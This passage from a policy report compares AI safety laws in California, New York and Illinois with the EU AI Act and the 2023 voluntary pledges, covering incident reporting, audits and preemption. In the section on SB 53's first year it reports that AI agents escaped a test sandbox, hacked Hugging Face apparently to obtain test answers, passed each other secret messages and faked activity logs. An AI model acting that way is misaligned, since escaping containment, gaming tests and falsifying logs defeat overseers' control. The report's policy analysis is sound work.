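None of the 2023 pledges mentioned employees who raise concerns. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who warns the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. In court, once the employee shows that the warning contributed to the retaliation, the company must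 prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the warning.

This is a real duty to act, but it covers only the few employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The governor's panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Other employees keep their rights to report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but contractors and outside testers are less protected.

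### The first year

It is hard to tell how well companies complied in 2026. Frameworks and transparency reports are public, but incident reports and internal risk summaries are not, and the state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until 1 January 2027. In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

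The first prominent allegation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own framework. The allegation concerned the kind of loose wording that the law gives developers an incentive to use. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that this was the first launch it was treating as having "High" cyber capability, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The framework required special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to prevent behaviour such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place.

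OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, according to Fortune (2026). It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify what it meant in the system card. Whoever was right, outsiders could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the system card. But if a company can settle what its framework means in the system card for a new release, the duty to comply with that framework loses much of its value.

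In July, OpenAI disclosed a far more serious incident, in which its models had broken out of an isolated testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a complaint the state later filed. On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

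That conclusion is defensible but not obvious. Nobody was injured, so the only type of incident that could apply is a model deceiving its developer. The law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception, and Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED mistakenly reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In July, Arnold and Llerena also thought it uncertain whether the agents had deceived OpenAI at all. By September, Mission Local had cited an independent report that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue.

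The remaining requirement is that the attack demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to meet, because the attack did limited damage compared with 50 casualties or $1 billion. But an autonomous cyberattack is one of the acts named in the definition of catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue over an unreported incident, and a court might disagree with the Office of Emergency Services. After the independent report, the office maintained that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

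### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued it under older laws on 16 November 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists claims under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the state's public nuisance provisions, but none under SB 53.

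The Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. But Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. If Bonta wins, the court could impose on OpenAI alone the kind of duty to act that the legislature left out of SB 53.

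Bonta alleges that OpenAI's public safety and security promises were deceptive. An OpenAI spokesman said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are right, investigators obtained information by subpoena that a year of mandatory incident reporting had not produced.

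### Evidence first, or companies writing their own rules?

The main criticism of SB 53 is that companies write the rules they have to follow. The legislature knowingly set no level of security for model weights, no list of tests and no capability that would bar a model from release. In another finding, legislators wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but nothing in the act requires due care.

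Supporters reply that the government did not know enough to write better rules. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a longer defence in November. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that acting too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws while companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards. Some of the study's contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

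The reply is persuasive for the frameworks, since outsiders used them to check a company's conduct in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. It is much less persuasive for incidents, because the law was meant to produce evidence but did not require a report on the most important AI safety incident of its first year. The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to disclose them and to let in outside investigators, who agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

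Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research.

Wiener has defended SB 53 as meaningful, but he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Newsom's office responded that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed AI legislation on independent audits in 2026.

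OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for incidents such as break-ins, and to adopt stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Both would be duties to act, and the monitoring would address a danger that the 2023 pledges missed. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The risk to smaller competitors is limited as long as the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

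On 7 December 2026, Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would go further still, as reported in Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). It would limit the share of computing power that leading developers could use for AI systems that build more capable successors. It would also require developers to publish monthly safety reports, which independent evaluators would verify.

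## The New York and Illinois laws and the federal effort to override them

New York and Illinois followed California with frontier AI laws that borrowed the definitions and most of the disclosure duties in California's law. New York's legislature had first passed a much stricter bill, which it replaced at the governor's request. Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The Trump administration and some members of Congress have pressed for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but by early December 2026 they had not overridden any of the three laws.

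### The bill New York passed in June 2025

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a model caused or materially enabled through weapons of mass destruction or autonomous crime.

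It required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm before releasing a frontier model, and it barred release if that risk would remain. Developers also had to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for five years after withdrawing the model.

The June text was also stricter than SB 53 on the security of model weights, the subject of pledge 3. It required developers to implement a written safety protocol describing reasonable security measures that would reduce the risk of theft, including by sophisticated attackers. A developer that accurately described its poor security would comply with California's disclosure rule but would have broken New York's law.

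When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and that the legislature had agreed to change it, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* dates the enactment to 19 December 2025. The replacement bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed on 8 January, repealed the original article and substituted a new one. Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March.

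The original New York act was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, or about 19 March 2026, and the amendment postponing everything to 1 January 2027 came eight days later. New York may therefore have briefly banned the release of unreasonably dangerous frontier models on paper, probably without any practical effect.

### What the amendment took out

| Subject | June 2025 text | Amended text |
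|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Put appropriate safeguards in place | Describe how the company applies safeguards |
| Testing | Keep records that let outsiders repeat the tests | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Release | No release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Describe how the company reviews risks before release |
| Model weights | Implement reasonable protections | Describe the protections |
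| Theft of weights | Report it if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Report it only if it leads to death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | The attorney general may seek an injunction | Not mentioned |

The amendment therefore changed New York's versions of pledges 1 and 3 from duties to act into duties to disclose. But a large frontier developer must also follow the framework it publishes, as in California.

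Hochul had a reasonable point about specificity. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model's risk of critical harm is "unreasonable", and a developer might have learned what the word meant only after the state sued it. But courts regularly apply standards of reasonable care. Vagueness also does not explain why the amendment narrowed the duty to report stolen weights, which was fairly clear, or why it cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

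The June text might also have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which California's Office of Emergency Services judged to fall outside SB 53. It applied when a model autonomously did something no user had requested, if the episode gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The state would still have had to connect the attack to critical harm, but would not have needed to show that the model had deceived its developer.

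### What New York adds to California's law

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that New York and California require as identical. The wording differs slightly, because New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each matter, while California requires it to describe the developer's approach. That might give New York a better argument against a developer that keeps its framework vague to avoid binding itself.

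The larger differences concern enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine, or have facts that support a reasonable belief, that one has occurred. California allows 15 days. However, New York now uses California's narrow definition of an incident, so it will receive the same few reports as California, but sooner.

New York could fix this without new legislation. The amended act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and lets it write rules. DWT notes that SB 53 gives no comparable power to the agency that oversees it, and that the New York department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. The act specifically allows the office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it could probably require reports of thefts and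 escapes that hurt nobody. It would have a harder time requiring particular tests or a minimum level of security, because the act contains no such duty for a rule to implement.

Large frontier developers must also register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, by filing a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. They must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a proportional share of the office's costs. Unlike a typical licensing law, the act lists no safety conditions for registering and no grounds for rejecting a complete statement. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

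Under New York's act, a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Three violations could therefore cost up to $7 million in New York, compared with at most $3 million in California. New York's act is weaker on one point because it has no whistleblower chapter like California's.

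New York set up most of this system in the autumn of 2026. The office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Hochul also suggested then that the state could require safeguards such as a kill switch, which the California bill that Newsom vetoed would have required. Registration opened on 10 November, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week after registration opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

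### The Illinois audit

Illinois went further than New York by requiring outside audits of companies' compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The bill had passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. An earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), would also have required developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols.

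The Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's definitions and its ten subjects for a frontier AI framework. It adds 72-hour incident reports, yearly registration and New York's penalties. Registration, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection start on 1 January 2027. The duty to publish a framework starts on 1 January 2028. The duty to hire an auditor starts on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

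The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. Section 15 covers incident reports, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have. This omission is unfortunate because California's experience suggests that incident reporting is the part of these laws that most needs outside scrutiny.

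The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority;
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

Developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do with financial audits. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The act does not create a body to approve auditors. Because it permits payment for services, it leaves unclear whether a firm that earns most of its income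 from testing one developer's models could audit that developer.

The auditor can see the unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, but the act sets no deadline for completing the report. Developers must retain an auditor each year from 2028, so the public may not see the first findings until late 2028 or 2029.

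A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The law sets no separate penalty for an unfavorable audit. But a developer that doesn't follow its own framework violates the law, so an auditor who records a material deviation gives the attorney general much of the evidence for a lawsuit. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project could only compare OpenAI's published documents with each other, whereas an Illinois auditor could have examined the company's internal records.

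### Whether the audit makes outside testing a duty

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from another law firm, describes the audit as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. That is accurate for the company's procedures. But an auditor could satisfy the Illinois act without ever using a model, while pledge 1 called for outside experts to help test the models themselves.

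A developer's framework might promise to test in-house whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to consult outside experts "where appropriate". If its auditor confirms from the records in 2028 that the developer ran the tests before release and applied the safeguards its framework prescribes, the auditor could report substantial compliance, even if the tests were poor and nobody outside the company had tried to get the model to help with a weapon. A demanding auditor might criticise the tests when assessing internal controls, but the act does not clearly require this.

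As in California, a company is required to have outside testing done only if it promises to in its framework. The Illinois law makes it more likely that someone will notice if the company breaks that promise.

Illinois's requirement to hire an auditor is a duty to act, but none of the eight pledges promised an audit, so pledge 1 remains a duty to disclose there. The closest voluntary counterpart is the auditor in the 2026 White House Accord, who also checks a company's controls. As under SB 53, pledges 2, 3 and 6 become duties to disclose in both states, while pledges 4, 5, 7 and 8 create no duty for developers.

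The differences between the three laws are mostly about enforcement:

| | California (SB 53) | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
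| General power to write rules | No | Yes | No |
| Registration | No | At least every two years | At least every year |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The executive order against state AI laws

Congress can displace state laws by passing a statute, but a president cannot do so by executive order and must instead persuade a court that a state law is invalid or pressure states in other ways. Trump turned to these methods after Congress failed to act.

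In July 2025 the Senate left a proposed five-year ban on state AI laws out of Trump's tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cites an estimate from the consumer group Public Citizen that the ban would have blocked at least 200 laws, including rules on deepfakes and self-driving vehicles. In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, but that attempt also failed.

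Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. WLF (2026), a commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation, quotes its aim of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order had three main parts:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026.
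- Agencies would look for ways to withhold federal money from states with such laws.

MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) also describes a less formal method, in which the White House puts direct political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah.

Colorado's AI law, which deals with discrimination by AI systems, was the only state AI law the order singled out. xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) says this was apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, arguing that states should not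 make models "alter truthful output to comply with DEI".

The intervention produced results before the court ruled on the merits. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided on a preliminary injunction, according to Jenner's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 2 May, Colorado legislators introduced a bill to remove the law's mandatory bias audits and disclosures and delay the law until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). The state had tried to rewrite the law twice before, so the lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the bill.

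The federal government does not appear to have sued California, New York or Illinois over their frontier laws, although DWT thought the first two could be "prime targets". These laws may be harder to attack than Colorado's. They do not dictate the content of models' outputs, so Sacks's argument against Colorado would not apply. The government could argue that they burden interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on pork, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Developers might also object that the laws compel speech, but that argument would be awkward for companies that had already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

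The order did little to discourage state legislators. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that states introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some from Republicans (Fortune, June 2026). Mary Edly-Allen, the Democratic state senator who sponsored the Illinois bill, dismissed Trump's threat: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The AP found no indication that the White House had withheld money or gone to court against a state law. That was true of the money, but the report omitted the Colorado intervention.

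### The federal framework and the bills in Congress

In March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework for AI, asking Congress to preempt state laws, including those that regulate "AI development". That phrase would cover all three frontier laws, which apply to companies because they train large models. The framework has no legal force. MultiState credits Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, with the first legislative text for a federal framework, on subjects including children's safety, platform liability and intellectual property.

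Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most serious proposal on frontier models, a draft of the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It would have made large developers take steps to address catastrophic risks and disclose them, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, it would have barred states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

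Parts of the draft would have been stricter than the state laws it suspended. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft required audits twice a year, compared with once a year in Illinois and none under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A federal requirement to address risks, not just describe them, could also have restored something like New York's original duty to act, depending on how precisely the final text defined the requirement.

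The suspension would still have had considerable drawbacks. If it had begun on 1 January 2027, it would have lasted until the end of 2029, blocking New York's law for its first three years and Illinois's audits for their first two. If the federal duties had turned out to be weak, states could not have strengthened them until 2030, by which time frontier models might have gone through several generations.

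This bargain satisfied few people. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state lawmakers feared losing their power to act. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late September, Congress seemed likely to pass nothing before the elections except perhaps a weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

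Preemption could also leave some companies with no duties because the 2023 pledges have an expiry clause. If a signatory treated the state laws as having ended its pledges, and Congress then displaced those laws without imposing duties of its own, the company would have no legal duty and, on its own reading, no voluntary one.

### One national standard or several state laws

Supporters of preemption usually argue that developers cannot efficiently comply with fifty different sets of rules, and that trying would slow the United States in its competition with China. Some want preemption without new federal rules. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy arm of an industry-backed political committee, argued that existing laws on fraud and product liability are enough, and that companies should move fast and settle problems in court later, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks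 shutdown*.

So far, the three frontier laws are weak evidence of this problem. A company can write one framework for all of them, and a single incident report sent within 72 hours would meet all three deadlines. GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI* quotes Hochul describing her law as part of a "unified benchmark" with California's. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) goes further and calls the three laws a de facto national compliance standard. Levi and colleagues instead see an emerging patchwork. The separate registrations, regulators and audits do add some cost, but it is modest for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

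The patchwork argument is more persuasive about future laws than current ones. New York's office can add reporting rules that no other state has, Hochul has raised the idea of a kill switch, and California's attorney general has proposed limits on AI systems that build their successors. Two states could eventually impose requirements that a single model cannot easily meet at the same time. Another objection is that a few large states are in effect setting safety rules for a technology people use everywhere, and voters in other states have no say in them.

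Illinois seems to accept the case for uniformity within its own borders, since its act bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models. The act also provides a way to reconcile state and federal rules without preemption. If a federal law has equivalent or stricter requirements for incident reporting and audits, the state can let developers satisfy the Illinois act by complying with the federal law. California and New York offer a similar option, but only for incident reports. Developers would then have one main set of rules, and the state law would remain in place if Congress later weakened the federal one.

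The Brennan Center argues against preemption on the grounds that states have long tested new kinds of regulation, such as California's data privacy law, and that there is only weak evidence that a patchwork of state laws does harm. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, called preemption without a federal standard "legislative malpractice" in *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states* (Whitford, 2025). Maroney's objection is strong against a plain ban on state laws, like the one the Senate dropped in 2025. It is weaker against the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which offered a federal standard. The dispute over that draft is whether its duties justified giving up state ones for three years.

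### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. This makes a ban on state laws that imposes no federal duties very unlikely, but strict federal rules still face an obstacle. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

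Each side can therefore block what the other most wants, so passing a federal law probably requires trading some preemption for some binding duties. WLF argued in June, when Republicans controlled both chambers, that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise. Londono sees an opening for light-touch rules that address the main concerns. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

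The states benefit from any delay in these negotiations, because their laws apply until Congress or a court overrides them. The New York act and the first parts of the Illinois act take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress convenes.

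## The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce the risks they pose and keep them secure, which is more than any of the three American state laws requires. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaching them. The Act does much less to turn pledge 6, on public reporting, into law, because most of the documents it requires go to regulators and business customers rather than the public.

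### Which models the Act covers

The Act applies to "providers", who develop a general-purpose model, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market. An American company is therefore covered once it offers such a model in Europe. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

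Heavier duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one and has no revenue condition. A company with $50 million in revenue that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would be subject to the full European duties and none under SB 53. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* describes a procedure by which the company could try to persuade the Commission that the model's specific characteristics make it safe enough to be excluded from the category.

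A fixed threshold covers more models as computing power gets cheaper. The independent experts who led drafting of the EU's code on systemic risk assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement published with the code in July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. The Commission is reviewing the threshold, according to its factpage *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

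### Who receives the documents

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, including those without systemic risk. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires providers to prepare four things:

| What the provider prepares | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
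| Information on the model's capabilities and limitations | Businesses that plan to build the model into their own AI systems |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Nobody in particular |
| A summary of the content used for training | The public |

In pledge 6, the companies promised to tell the public about their models' tests and limitations. Article 53 requires providers to give evaluation results only to officials who request them, and to disclose limitations to business customers. The only document that every provider must publish is about training data, which pledge 6 did not mention.

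Officials who receive the documentation must not disclose trade secrets or other confidential information. SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so it is stronger than the Act on public reporting.

Under the European arrangement, regulators learn more than the public does. A company can give the AI Office details that would be dangerous to publish, such as how close a model came to helping someone make a weapon. Under pledge 6, companies could withhold such results from everyone.

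Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, do not need to prepare the first two documents unless the model has systemic risk.

### What Article 55 adds

Article 55 contains four further duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing";
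- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The first of these makes red-teaming mandatory, so a developer that ran no adversarial tests would violate Article 55 even if it disclosed that it had run none. The duty to mitigate also goes beyond pledge 1, which did not commit companies to act on a bad test result.

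| Pledge | Provision of the AI Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Article 55: evaluate and adversarially test the model | Duty to act |
| 2. Information sharing | Article 55: report serious incidents to the authorities | Duty to disclose |
| 3. Security of model weights | Article 55: protect the model and its infrastructure | Duty to act |
| 4. Bounties for outside reports | None | No duty |
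| 5. Watermarks and provenance data | Article 50, a separate rule on marking AI-generated content | See the next section |
| 6. Public reporting | Article 53: four documents, mostly for officials and customers | Duty to disclose |
| 7. Research on societal risks | No duty to do research, though Article 55 covers some of the same risks | No duty |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | None | No duty |

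The EU duty corresponding to pledge 2 is narrower than the pledge. Companies do not have to share information with one another or report attempts to get around their safeguards unless those attempts cause a serious incident.

The EU AI Act partly covers the societal risks that were dropped from the American instruments. It defines systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole", but the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market. Ordinary bias in a chatbot's answers about job applicants may not qualify as systemic risk, because much weaker models show it too.

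Legislators have amended the Act without weakening these duties. The amending package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, passed the European Parliament on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). It mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. The Commission's consolidated text marks no change to Article 53. Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, written after the amendments, lists the same four Article 55 duties as before.

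Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

### The Code of Practice and its legal status

The terms "adequate" cybersecurity and "state-of-the-art" evaluation are open to interpretation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives companies more detailed guidance. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from providers and civil society. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and the one on safety and security corresponds to Article 55.

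The Code is voluntary and creates no binding obligations of its own, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission also promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

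A company that does not sign the Code has to justify its alternative approach to the Commission. The Code is therefore much harder to ignore than the 2023 pledges, which companies could decline to make without having to explain themselves.

The Commission could still find that a company that signed the code had breached Article 55. Under the Act, following a formal European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, but following a code only helps a company demonstrate compliance. The Commission also takes commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine.

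### Which companies signed

Seven of the sixteen companies that made the 2023 pledges are on the Commission's list of signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The nine not on the list are Adobe, Apple, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

A company missing from the list of signatories did not necessarily refuse to sign. Palantir and Scale AI, for instance, mostly do work other than developing general-purpose models. Meta, however, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

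None of the sixteen companies signed only part of the Code. xAI, which never joined the 2023 pledges, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

The list of signatories has become slightly shorter. Kroet (2025) reported 26 companies among the first to sign, while the Commission now lists 21 full signatories as well as xAI. But the large developers matter most for Article 55, and the Commission says most of the relevant ones have signed.

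### What the safety chapter asks for

The chapter's text (available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) is far more specific than the pledges or Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter set a minimum standard well beyond what the industry was doing, but would improve safety only if companies widely adopted it.

Signatories must assess four risks for every covered model. These overlap considerably with the test subjects in pledge 1:

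| Subject in pledge 1 | Treatment in the Code |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Compulsory, with nuclear risks added |
| Cyber capabilities | Compulsory |
| Self-replication | Part of "loss of control", which is compulsory |
| Tool use and control of physical systems | Possible sources of risk to consider |
| Bias and discrimination | Examples to consider when looking for further risks |

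The remaining risk that providers must assess is harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort the beliefs of a large population. Pledge 1 did not mention this risk.

A signatory sets measurable levels of capability for each of these risks and explains in advance which levels it would accept. It promises to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. This resembles the ban on dangerous releases that New York removed from its RAISE Act. Companies write their own criteria, which is a weakness, but the AI Office sees an unredacted copy and can challenge them.

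**Outside evaluators.** Companies must test the model themselves and also have qualified outsiders evaluate it. An evaluator is independent only if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or for its management. The company must give evaluators adequate time and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so the one week of testing that OpenAI reportedly gave GPT-4o would fall short.

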